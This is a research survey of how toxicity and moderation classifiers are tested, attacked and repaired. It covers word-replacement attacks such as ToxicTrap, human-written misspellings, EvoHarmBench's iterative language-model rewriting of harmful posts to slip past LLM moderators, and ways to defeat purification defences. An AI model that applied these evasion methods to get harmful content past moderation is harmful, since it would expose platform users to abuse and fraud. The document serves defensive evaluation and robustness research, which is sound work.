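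Some disagreement about labels depends on who is reading. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 2,520 ToxiGen posts, each from three members of the group it mentions and three other people. They also added short conversations around many of the posts and collected ratings of those versions. Across the whole dataset, the labels from the two sets of annotators differed for 27.5% of the posts. In most of these cases, outsiders saw harm where group members did not, but for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. If a classifier allows a post that only outsiders consider toxic, whether that is an error depends on whose judgement the operator's rule follows.

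A "competent reader" must also know what a text refers to. ToxiGen's annotators rated a friendly message thanking a misogynistic online movement as harmless, probably because they did not recognise the movement's name.

Only some differences in annotation are real disputes. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they reviewed their differences, corrected mistakes and set aside cases where both answers could be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences came from different but defensible readings of the comment.

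People can disagree about whether a rewrite preserves meaning, as they do about toxicity. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged that 82% of 282 claims had kept their meaning after a language model rewrote them, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25).

Texts that divide careful readers don't qualify as adversarial inputs, so a tester could count only errors on texts with unanimous labels. For ToxiGen, that would exclude the 45% of statements on which its annotators disagreed, including many of the subtle ones the dataset was built to provide. Reporting separate error rates for unanimous and divided texts would keep the results on those statements.

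### Language models as annotators

Because human annotation is slow and expensive, testers may prefer to have a language model check the labels. However, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

A bias that many models share is more serious, because agreement between them would hide it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used "you" and similar words at least four times. A single crowd member flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. All seven models tested had the same tendency.

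If a tester searched for posts that Haiku labels toxic and a moderation classifier allows, the search would tend to find harmless comments that address the reader, and the tester would record the classifier's correct decisions as errors. To reduce the work people must do, Yue and Vance use the model's labels to select which comments people read, sampling at random with known probabilities. They then use the human labels to correct the estimate for the whole collection. With this method, a thousand human labels were enough to reject a false trend that Haiku's labels had produced.

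## Experiments on retraining and repairing classifiers

Developers usually repair a classifier by adding texts it misclassified, with the correct labels, to its training data. Whether this seems to work depends on how they test it. Suppose the business board's developers generate 1,000 match reports that their classifier misses and retrain it on 800 of them, and it then catches 180 of the other 200. It may have learned that a post about transfer fees can still be about sport, or only that the generator's posts often open with the name of a club, which wouldn't help with posts that people write. The developers also chose all 200 test posts because the old classifier missed them, so a retrained one would probably catch some of them whatever it had learned.

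The developers learn more by attacking the retrained classifier again, or by testing it on texts that people wrote to fool a classifier. They also need to check that it still works on ordinary posts.

### Imitating human attackers

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) retrained a classifier on human attacks from one round of data collection plus machine-written imitations of them, then tested it on human attacks from later rounds. They used two collections, ANLI and DynaHate. In each round, people wrote texts to fool a classifier, and developers then trained a stronger one on those texts for people to attack next. ANLI contains pairs of statements with the same three labels as MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither), and DynaHate contains hateful and harmless posts.

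The simpler method, direct imitation, fine-tunes the language model T5 on the human attacks. T5 receives the part of an example that the attacker left unchanged, along with the correct label, and learns to write the rest. For ANLI, it receives the first statement and writes the second. For hate speech, it receives the first half of a post and writes the second half.

The second method, ICE ("imitation and controlled exploration"), adapts PPLM. It uses the gradient of a separate small classifier to push the text towards its true label, whereas ALICE rewards words that push the classifier under test towards the wrong one. ICE relies on imitating human attacks to make the text difficult. It therefore adds the preference for the true label that the steering formulas lacked, and it doesn't need gradient access to the classifier it is meant to repair.

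#### How ICE works

The published pseudocode has the following steps.

1. Fine-tune T5 on the human attacks, both to write the attacked part of each example and to predict its label.
2. Freeze T5 and train a single-layer classifier to predict the label from T5's activations.
3. Take one human attack, give T5 the unchanged part, and let it write a token.
4. Compute a loss for the text so far and take ten gradient steps to reduce it. Then write the next token, and continue to the end of the sentence.
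5. Restore the saved copy of T5 and go on to the next attack.

The loss in step 4 is

L = −ln p(y | x, a) + λ · R(a, h)

where x is the unchanged part, a is the new text so far, y is the true label and p is the small classifier's probability for it. R is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the generator departs from the human attacker's text h. It does a similar job to PPLM's penalty for departing from the original GPT-2, except that it ties the generator to one particular attack.

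Suppose the first statement is that a club sold its stadium and now rents it, and the label is "contradicts". After "The club", T5 might assign "rents" and "owns" about the same probability. If the small classifier associates "owns" with that label, the gradient steps should make "owns" more likely.

The paper describes step 4 in two incompatible ways. According to the prose, the generator adjusts its "steering signal", meaning its activations, as PPLM does. But the pseudocode unfreezes T5 and takes the gradient with respect to its weights. Shifting the activations affects only the current text, but changing the weights would also affect every later text, so the pseudocode has to restore a saved copy of the weights. Anyone reproducing ICE would have to choose between the two methods.

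A single-layer classifier would normally be unreliable on texts that people designed to fool a much larger model. Sinha and colleagues get around this by generating new texts from the same attacks they trained the classifier on. The generator could simply repeat those attacks, so they sample at a higher temperature to add variety. They find that ICE mostly recombines phrases. In one case, it took a claim about a county's population growth and applied it to a ski resort from another example.

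#### Results on statement pairs

The classifier was BERT-Large, trained on ordinary statement pairs and on the first round of human attacks. The table shows its accuracy on three rounds after further training on different generated texts.

| Added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
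| ICE, imitating ordinary pairs | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE, imitating round 1 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Before it saw the imitations, the classifier did no better on the later rounds than guessing, which would give about 33% accuracy with three possible labels. ICE raised its accuracy on round 2 by almost 11 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 points over three runs, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. Most of the gain disappeared when ICE imitated ordinary pairs instead of attacks, which suggests that it came mainly from imitating the human attacks.

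Adding the imitations to the training data worked about as well on round 3 as adding a second round of human attacks. Accuracy was 39.9% after training on round 1 plus ICE, compared with 38.4% after training on the human attacks from rounds 1 and 2. Round 2 has about 45,000 training examples, so using imitations instead could save a lot of effort. Adding ICE to both human rounds still helped, but less, raising accuracy on round 3 from 38.4% to 42.8%.

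The generators need a fair number of human attacks to imitate. With 100 examples, direct imitation made the classifier slightly worse on both later rounds, but with about 1,000 it improved accuracy on both.

Along with this improvement, accuracy on MNLI's ordinary pairs fell from 86% before any adversarial training to 77% after training on round 1 and 66% after adding ICE's texts. An operator whose users mostly write ordinary posts might well prefer the unrepaired classifier.

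#### Results on hate speech

For hate speech, the paper reports the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The classifier had already trained on the human texts from rounds 1 and 2, and the generators imitated those from round 2.

| Added to the training data | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
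|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ICE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

ICE was the only method that improved the AUC on both later rounds, but by just 0.02 each time. The standard errors were 0.024 and 0.018, so either gain could easily be due to chance. The larger gain on round 2 shows that the classifier got better at the kind of attack it had trained on. The evidence that ICE protects moderation classifiers against future human attacks is therefore weak, and it comes mainly from a different task.

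The tests in both tasks also used attacks that people had written earlier against other models. Nobody wrote new attacks against the repaired classifiers, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers might adapt to them.

#### Did better labels or higher success rates help?

The researchers read 100 statement pairs generated by each of three methods and checked their labels. They then measured how often the correctly labelled pairs fooled the classifier trained on round 1.

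| Method | Correct labels | Fooled the classifier | Accuracy on round 2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

ICE kept the true label twice as often as direct imitation. This is some of the clearest evidence that a gradient can keep generated text consistent with its label, although the two methods also differ in other ways. The benefit for the retrained classifier is much less clear. ICE led direct imitation by only about 1.5 standard errors on round 2 and trailed it slightly on round 3. A classifier can apparently learn something useful from generated texts even when more than half of them are mislabelled.

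TextFooler had the highest success rate, but retraining on its examples did not help on round 2. Sinha and colleagues conclude that neither success rate nor label accuracy indicates which attack will produce the best training data. They found no statistically significant correlation between either measure and accuracy after retraining. But the labels were checked for only three methods, and a correlation over three points would have to be almost perfect to be significant.

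TextFooler's result may also have another cause. After training on its texts, the classifier scored 7% on MNLI and 13% on SNLI, another collection of ordinary pairs. A classifier that had learned nothing would score about 33%, so this one must have learned to give wrong answers. Mislabelled training texts could cause this if the errors followed a pattern. The experiment is good evidence that a high success rate doesn't guarantee useful training data, but it doesn't show that correctly labelled word replacements would be useless.

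### Retraining on ALICE's texts

If a classifier's errors are especially instructive, ALICE's texts should be good training data. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two classifiers on equal numbers of texts from ALICE and from ordinary top-k sampling. One was HateBERT, whose scores had guided ALICE, and the other was a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. The table gives the AUC on three collections of human-written text and on ToxiGen's own test set.

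| Test set | HateBERT, ALICE | HateBERT, top-k | RoBERTa, ALICE | RoBERTa, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DynaHate | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ToxiGen | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

ALICE's texts gave better results than ordinary samples on ToxiGen, where the test texts also came from GPT-3. On human-written text, ALICE was ahead in four of the six comparisons, usually by only 0.01, but well behind in HateBERT's results on DynaHate, and its average advantage was zero. Steering towards HateBERT's errors therefore made no consistent difference to how well the classifiers handled human-written text.

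Retraining on generated text generally helped. Before retraining, the AUC on the human-written collections was between 0.47 and 0.65. Training on ALICE's texts and the ordinary samples together raised the AUC to between 0.54 and 0.71 and gave the best or joint best result on every test set. The combined set was also twice as large, so the extra gain could come from its size as much as from the mixture.

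Wrong labels may have made ALICE's texts less useful for training. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained on each prompt's intended label, but annotators found many of the texts ALICE generated from toxic prompts harmless or ambiguous (about 60% in the small comparison with top-k sampling and a third in the larger sample). The classifiers therefore learned to flag some harmless statements, many of which HateBERT had correctly allowed. Fine-tuning on the same texts with human labels would show whether the classifier's errors are useful for training, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

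### Attacking the retrained classifier again

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) repeated their attack, ToxicTrap, after retraining the classifier. ToxicTrap takes a toxic text that the classifier detects and changes one word at a time until the classifier labels it benign. It first ranks the words by how much the score changes when an "unknown word" marker replaces each one. It then tries synonyms and small spelling changes, starting with the most influential word. The attack needs only the classifier's scores.

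The researchers retrained one version of a BERT classifier for offensive and hateful tweets on texts from ToxicTrap, and another on texts from five different attacks. The table gives F1 and recall on ordinary tweets, averaged over the three classes (benign, offensive and hateful).

| Training | ToxicTrap's success rate | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial texts | 72.2% | 0.730 | 0.710 |
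| ToxicTrap's texts | 11.2% | 0.738 | 0.723 |
| Texts from five other attacks | 6.1% | 0.685 | 0.641 |

This is stronger evidence than accuracy on a fixed set of old errors, because the attack could search for new weaknesses in the retrained classifier. It mostly failed, even when the retraining data included none of ToxicTrap's texts. Against the classifier retrained on those texts, the attack also needed more queries on average (75 instead of 48) and changed a third of the words instead of a fifth.

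The other attacks, however, make small changes to an existing text, as ToxicTrap does, so a classifier that learns to handle them has probably learned a good deal about handling ToxicTrap. The experiment didn't include fluent text written from scratch or attacks written by people.

ToxicTrap also looks for only one kind of error, toxic text that the classifier allows. A classifier could therefore resist it by flagging more text, including harmless text. Retraining on toxic texts had this effect in the TaeBench experiments until the researchers added harmless adversarial texts. Of the two versions retrained on ToxicTrap's own texts, one had a stable F1, which makes a large shift of this kind unlikely on ordinary tweets. The other had lower F1 and recall, which leaves more room for doubt. Neither version was tested on harmless texts altered to look toxic.

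### Four ways to repair a toxicity classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga used the adversarial texts from their attacks on BERT and RoBERTa to compare three repairs with the unrepaired classifiers.

The first repair, head suppression, requires no retraining. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Each of these BERT and RoBERTa models has 144 heads in total. The researchers switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero, and recorded whether the classifier then did better on the adversarial texts. They then suppressed the two heads that made the most difference.

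The second repair is adversarial training on shifted embeddings, using what is called the fast gradient method. At each training step, the program moves the embeddings x a fixed distance ε in the direction that most increases the classifier's error J:

x′ = x + ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖

The classifier then learns to give the shifted embeddings the original label. Because x′ usually doesn't correspond to any text, this method avoids both the rounding problem and the question of fluency. The third repair, data augmentation, adds the finished adversarial texts to the training data, one for every three ordinary texts.

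Each cell of the table gives the accuracy on ordinary text, followed by the accuracy on adversarial text.

| Classifier | No repair | Head suppression | Shifted embeddings | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
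| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

The ranking reverses between the datasets. On Jigsaw, head suppression did best on adversarial text and lowered performance on ordinary text by less than one percentage point, while data augmentation lowered it by 6 to 11 points. On ToxiGen, data augmentation did best without lowering performance on ordinary text, and head suppression came last. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the reversal to the Jigsaw classifiers' heavy dependence on a single head, which the attack exploits, whereas the ToxiGen classifiers spread the task over many heads.

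#### What head suppression costs

The mix of labels could explain the Jigsaw results more simply. Only 7.9% of the ordinary Jigsaw comments are toxic, so a classifier that allowed everything would be 92.1% accurate on them. Most of the adversarial Jigsaw texts are harmless too, and the classifier wrongly flagged them. On the full sets of successful attacks, allowing everything would score at least 88% for BERT and 76% for RoBERTa, which is higher than any of the repairs scored. If the comparison used texts with a similar mix, a repair could do well on Jigsaw just by making the classifier flag fewer comments.

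Another of the paper's experiments, which varied the share of toxic comments in the ordinary test set, suggests that head suppression does this. Suppressing RoBERTa's two heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that accuracy fell by about 41 points on toxic comments and rose by about 3 points on harmless ones. The small drop in the table therefore hides a large loss in the classifier's main function, detecting toxic comments.

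Furniturewala and Zubiaga also describe these heads as detectors of toxic text, and they found the same heads when they searched with only half of the adversarial texts. Their account of how the classifiers work may therefore be sound even if switching the heads off is a poor repair. In Llama Guard 2, suppressing one head recovered 37.3 percentage points of accuracy on adversarial ToxiGen texts, but the researchers did not measure the effect on ordinary text.

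#### Unstable training and old test texts

Adversarial training on shifted embeddings was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on the adversarial texts was 69.0% after one pass through the training data and 12.4% after two. BERT's fell from 42.7% to 10.9% between the third and fourth passes. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed near 94% throughout, so a developer who monitored only that figure would have missed these drops. The table reports the best pass for each classifier. Training on ToxiGen was much more stable.

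The adversarial test texts had already fooled the original classifiers, so any change to a classifier's weights will probably lead it to classify some of them correctly. Retraining on ordinary text alone would be a useful control, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not include it. They also did not report new attacks on the repaired classifiers. An attacker with gradient access could run the same attack on a classifier with two heads switched off and might succeed about as often as before.

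### Detecting altered text

An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and screen its inputs. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects word replacements with ELECTRA, an existing encoder. ELECTRA was trained to identify which words in a text a small model had replaced with plausible alternatives, so it should also flag the words replaced by attacks such as TextFooler.

The detector, RTD-Guard, masks the five tokens that ELECTRA scores as most likely to be replacements and runs the classifier on the text before and after masking. The detection score is the squared change in the classifier's confidence in its original prediction, and the detector flags texts that score above a threshold (0.09 by default). For example, if an altered match report's "business" probability drops from 0.80 to 0.30 after masking, the score is 0.25 and the detector flags it. An ordinary post that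 drops from 0.80 to 0.70 scores 0.01, so the detector doesn't flag it.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, RTD-Guard caught between 96% and 100% of the texts altered by four word-replacement attacks on BERT classifiers of news and reviews. A filter based on GPT-2's perplexity caught between 14% and 70%, and did worst against the attacks that choose replacements to fit the context.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for moderation. If 5 of the business board's 1,000 daily posts were altered, the detector would catch all or nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. RTD-Guard also slows the system. Processing 2,444 news items took 35 seconds with it and 9 seconds with the classifier alone, although a competing detector that deletes each word in turn took 384 seconds.

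RTD-Guard's main limitation for fluent adversarial inputs is that it relies on traces of word replacement. When a language model writes a match report from scratch, it replaces no words, so ELECTRA may flag nothing. The tests included neither such texts nor an attacker who knows about the detector. ELECTRA is publicly available, so an attacker with gradient access to it could add its suspicion score to an energy function and search for texts that fool both the classifier and the detector.

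### Purifying text before classification

Purification methods try to remove an attack instead of detecting it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys several that draw on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. MaskPure repeatedly hides random words and fills the gaps with a masked language model. DiffuseDef adds noise to the internal representation of the text in the classifier's encoder, removes the noise with a trained network, and combines several such results before the final layer assigns a label.

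These purification methods rely on small changes being enough to undo an attack. If a match report gets past the classifier only because of one synonym, replacing that word with a more common one may restore the correct decision. But purification could also change the true label, for example if the masked model replaced "striker" with "lawyer" in a sentence about a contract. If a fluent text scores low because of its whole subject, such as stadium finance, it may still get past the classifier after a few words are replaced.

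Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published attack designed to defeat either MaskPure or DiffuseDef. The reported results come from attacks that were not adapted to the purification step. Research on images gives reason for caution, because diffusion-based purifiers also seemed effective there until researchers computed gradients through the whole purification process. One such attack lowered the accuracy of protected classifiers by about 20 percentage points on a standard set of small images and by about 10 on a set of larger ones.

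Attacking a text purifier in this way is harder because the purifier fills each gap with a word chosen at random. A tester could replace that random choice with Gumbel-softmax, or run the purifier several times on each candidate text and average the classifier's scores. The second option needs only access to the classifier's scores, but with ten runs per candidate, a 50-query search would take 500 queries.

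## Tests of deployed services and of text that people write

The experiments described so far used text written or altered by programs, or by people whom researchers had asked to fool a classifier. There is less evidence about how classifiers handle what people post for their own reasons and how live services perform, and much of it concerns disguised words rather than fluent prose.

### Misspellings collected from real posts

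Ye, Le and Lee (2025) assembled *NoisyHate*, a set of toxic comments containing misspellings that people had used online. Only the misspelled words come from those people; the sentences around them come from the Jigsaw collection. In the 2023 preprint, they started with 2,120 comments and kept 1,339 after human checks.

The misspellings came from ANTHRO, a tool built from 18 million sentences and introduced in *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022). ANTHRO gives each word a code based on its sound, reading digits and symbols as the letters they resemble. It then looks for other words that have the same code and differ by only a few characters, so it would match "striker" with "stryker". It found more than 600,000 variants, but it can't find euphemisms or new slang terms because they don't sound like the words they replace.

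Le and colleagues compared these variants with generated ones by using four attacks to alter offensive words and checking how many of the altered versions occurred in real comments. On Reddit, they counted a variant only if at least 50 people had used it.

| Attack | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.3% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
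| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The first three attacks follow fixed rules, such as swapping neighbouring letters, and most of what they produce for news comments is text that nobody writes. TextBugger's low percentage is a little misleading because it generated far more variants than ANTHRO. About 11,000 of TextBugger's 152,000 variants were ones that people write, compared with about 16,000 of ANTHRO's 29,000. A tester who uses TextBugger therefore covers a good deal of what people write, along with many variants that nobody writes.

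According to *NoisyHate*, human-written misspellings still mislead BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective API. Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. It detected 95% of them in their original form, 90% when a quarter of the words had human-written misspellings, and 82% when half did. (Their paper calls these figures precision, but they are detection rates because all the comments were toxic.) Detection fell to 12% when a program chose the words and misspellings for their effect on a classifier and could also use TextBugger's variants.

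The figure for real evaders probably lies between 12% and 82%, since they don't pick words at random but can't test thousands of variants. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked people which words in a post they would disguise. Disguising those words reduced the classifiers' performance almost as much as a white-box attack, so people seem to have a good idea of which words a classifier relies on.

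### EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* starts from 5,002 posts that moderation missed on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms and that users later reported. They include advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam. Experts wrote down what each post really meant and how its author had disguised it. The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises.

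For each group, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrites the posts according to a shared strategy. The moderator under test decides whether to block each rewrite and gives a reason. DeepSeek also compares each rewrite with the original and scores how recognisable the harmful intent still is. It then uses this feedback to propose a better strategy, which the program keeps only if the group's average score improves. After 12 rounds, a rewrite counts as a success if it passes moderation and has an intent score of at least 0.5.

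The 13 moderators were language models with a moderation prompt, not the systems that platforms run. Seven were large models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of which now have successors. On average, these seven missed 38.4% of the original posts and 80.3% of the final rewrites (range 73.0% to 88.8%). The other six were small open models, which missed 91.2% of the final rewrites. Fine-tuning three of the small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform changed their failure rates by at most about three percentage points.

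Every post in the collection had already got past a platform's filter, so even the 38.4% is not a miss rate for ordinary harmful posts. The prompts also told the moderators to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient. Both conditions were the same before and after rewriting, so they don't explain the increase.

#### Checking that the intent survived

Two annotators and a supervisor read 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and judged whether each was still harmful.

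| DeepSeek's intent score | Rewrites | Still harmful, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 272 | 83.8% |
| Below 0.5 | 166 | 77.1% |

The score barely separates rewrites that kept their intent from those that lost it, and the 6.7-point difference could be due to chance. The researchers call their 80.3% success rate a conservative lower bound because people found harm in many rewrites that the score had rejected. But about 16% of the rewrites it accepted were not harmful, and removing those lowers the rate to about 67%. Even if all the other rewrites had passed moderation, only about 77% of them would have been judged harmful, for a total of roughly 82%. The true rate is therefore probably between 67% and 82%, far above the 38.4% for the original posts.

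People checked only whether the rewrites conveyed the meaning, not whether they were grammatical. Many of the rewrites use sound-alike words, altered characters or coded expressions, so they are readable to people who know the conventions but not fluent in the sense of having low perplexity.

#### The rewriting model matters as much as the moderator

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the success rate was 73.0% when DeepSeek did the rewriting, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. For about four-fifths of the requests, GPT-5.5 refused or returned harmless text or a warning. Gemini had already missed 37.1% of the original human-written posts, so 12 rounds of rewriting by Qwen3-32B added very little. The failure rate in this kind of test depends on both models, and a moderator may look robust only because the rewriting model was weak or refused many requests.

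*EvoHarmBench* contains no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### Should test inputs be fluent?

Most methods in the earlier sections use a language model to keep their text fluent, and Zhu and colleagues included only texts with reasonable grammar in TaeBench. Some researchers think fluency is the wrong requirement.

#### The case for fluent inputs

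The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that inputs with invalid words or broken syntax can hardly threaten a real system, because people and grammar checkers easily spot them. It accepts such inputs only as training data for making a classifier more robust. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation for the attack library TextAttack, similarly notes that a spelling corrector can undo attacks based on typing errors.

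In Le and colleagues' tests, DeepWordBug fooled BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on 38% to 68% of toxic texts. After three simple filters had removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected spelling, it succeeded on at most 4%.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence from a live service. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, they sent more than 107,000 comments to AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming platform Twitch. They used channels that only they could see and set the filters for hateful content to their strictest level.

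| Collection | Origin of the texts | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | Online posts | 19% | 91% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets | 6% | 97% |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 7% | 98% |
| DynaHate | People trying to fool a classifier | 41% | 59% |

AutoMod did worst on the two collections of implicit hate, which contain few slurs. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them. On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged 41% of the hateful texts and 41% of the harmless ones, so its flags did not distinguish between them. A spelling corrector could not fix these errors because the words are already spelled correctly.

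The problem also occurs outside Twitch. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports an audit that sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five too often missed implicit hate speech and blocked replies that argued against hate.

#### The case against requiring fluency

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero To Z'eroe*, argue that paraphrasing attacks are less realistic on social media than changes to individual characters. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue more generally that security research should start from what real attackers want. Someone who posts a banned advertisement wants customers to understand it and doesn't mind if it looks odd.

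Shukla and colleagues made small changes to 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod had caught every time, and for some kinds of change it then caught only 4%. Simple filters are also much less effective against human-written misspellings than against DeepWordBug. With all three filters in place, ANTHRO, which uses such misspellings, still succeeded on 74% of texts on average. Spelling correctors learn from common mistakes, so they can miss the new misspellings that people invent to evade moderation.

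Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, tested thirteen moderation systems with harmful text whose visual arrangement let people recognise it. They report that people recognised the text over 86% of the time, while the systems detected it less than 1% of the time after three queries. Conventional attacks on characters and words evaded the same systems 5% to 63% of the time.

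#### What people actually do

The dispute would be easy to settle if anyone knew what share of real evasion is fluent. The collections of human text can't be used to estimate it because of how researchers selected the text. ANTHRO looks only for altered spellings. *EvoHarmBench* began with posts that had escaped moderation, but a language model then kept only those that showed signs of disguise. The model would probably have dropped a post that evaded moderation with an ordinary, well-written sentence.

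The Twitch results suggest that classifiers often make errors on fluent text, whether or not the writer intends them. AutoMod missed 94% of the hateful tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, though the people who wrote them were not necessarily trying to evade moderation. Developers therefore have good reason to test fluent text even if deliberate evaders prefer to disguise their words.

Adversarial inputs still shouldn't have to be fluent, because a misspelled post such as "Stryker scores twice in cup final" can have an obvious true label. A search that rewards low perplexity tends to avoid such posts, so even if it finds no errors, the classifier may still fail on misspellings. Developers need a separate test for misspellings, and lists of human-written variants are a better source of test inputs than gradient-based search.

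### The limits of testing live services

#### Services change without notice

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) found that Perspective's scores had changed without a formal announcement to users. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of texts, with a later version of Perspective moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. This cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

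A change like this can make an attack look better or worse than it is. Suppose a tester collects 200 match reports that the business board's service misses in March, and the service catches 120 of them in June. The operator may have repaired the classifier, or just made it flag more posts of every kind. The tester can't tell which without a version number or a set of harmless posts scored on both dates.

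Perspective will close at the end of December 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering users direct help in moving to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat tests of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will still be able to reanalyse old results, but they won't be able to find out how it would have scored a new adversarial input.

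#### Thresholds and rules differ

Someone testing a service from outside usually takes the true labels from a public dataset, whose definition of hate or toxicity may not match the service's rules. Even the published rules may differ from what the service enforces. Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when people use them in an empowering way, but AutoMod at a middle setting blocked 89.5% of the harmless examples that Shukla and colleagues tested.

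Thresholds cause similar problems. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores using a set of texts that was half toxic, a far higher share than on most real sites. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of comments with that score are toxic. Many researchers also chose a cutoff without explaining their choice, which makes their miss rates hard to compare.

#### Outsiders see only part of the system

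Some of the messages that Shukla and colleagues sent disappeared without reaching either the chat or AutoMod's list of blocked messages. The researchers suspect that an earlier, undocumented filter removed them. Of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender, 55% disappeared, so the results for that category are a poor measure of AutoMod itself.

Twitch also repeatedly banned the researchers' accounts, even though they stayed within its posting rate limits, and the researchers ended up creating 30 developer accounts. Platforms can monitor how an account behaves as well as what it writes. A search that needs dozens of attempts may therefore succeed against a classifier but fail on the platform that uses it, because the platform closes the account first. Laboratory success rates don't account for this protection.

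Outsiders also rarely know how often people try to evade moderation. If 20 posts about sport appear on the business board in a week, the filter may have missed half of 40 attempts or 1% of 2,000. Only the operator can see the blocked posts. It learns about missed posts mainly from user reports, and readers who like a post have no reason to report it. Twitch, X and Meta publish totals for harmful content and the action they took on it, but nobody can tell from a count of removed posts how many others stayed up.
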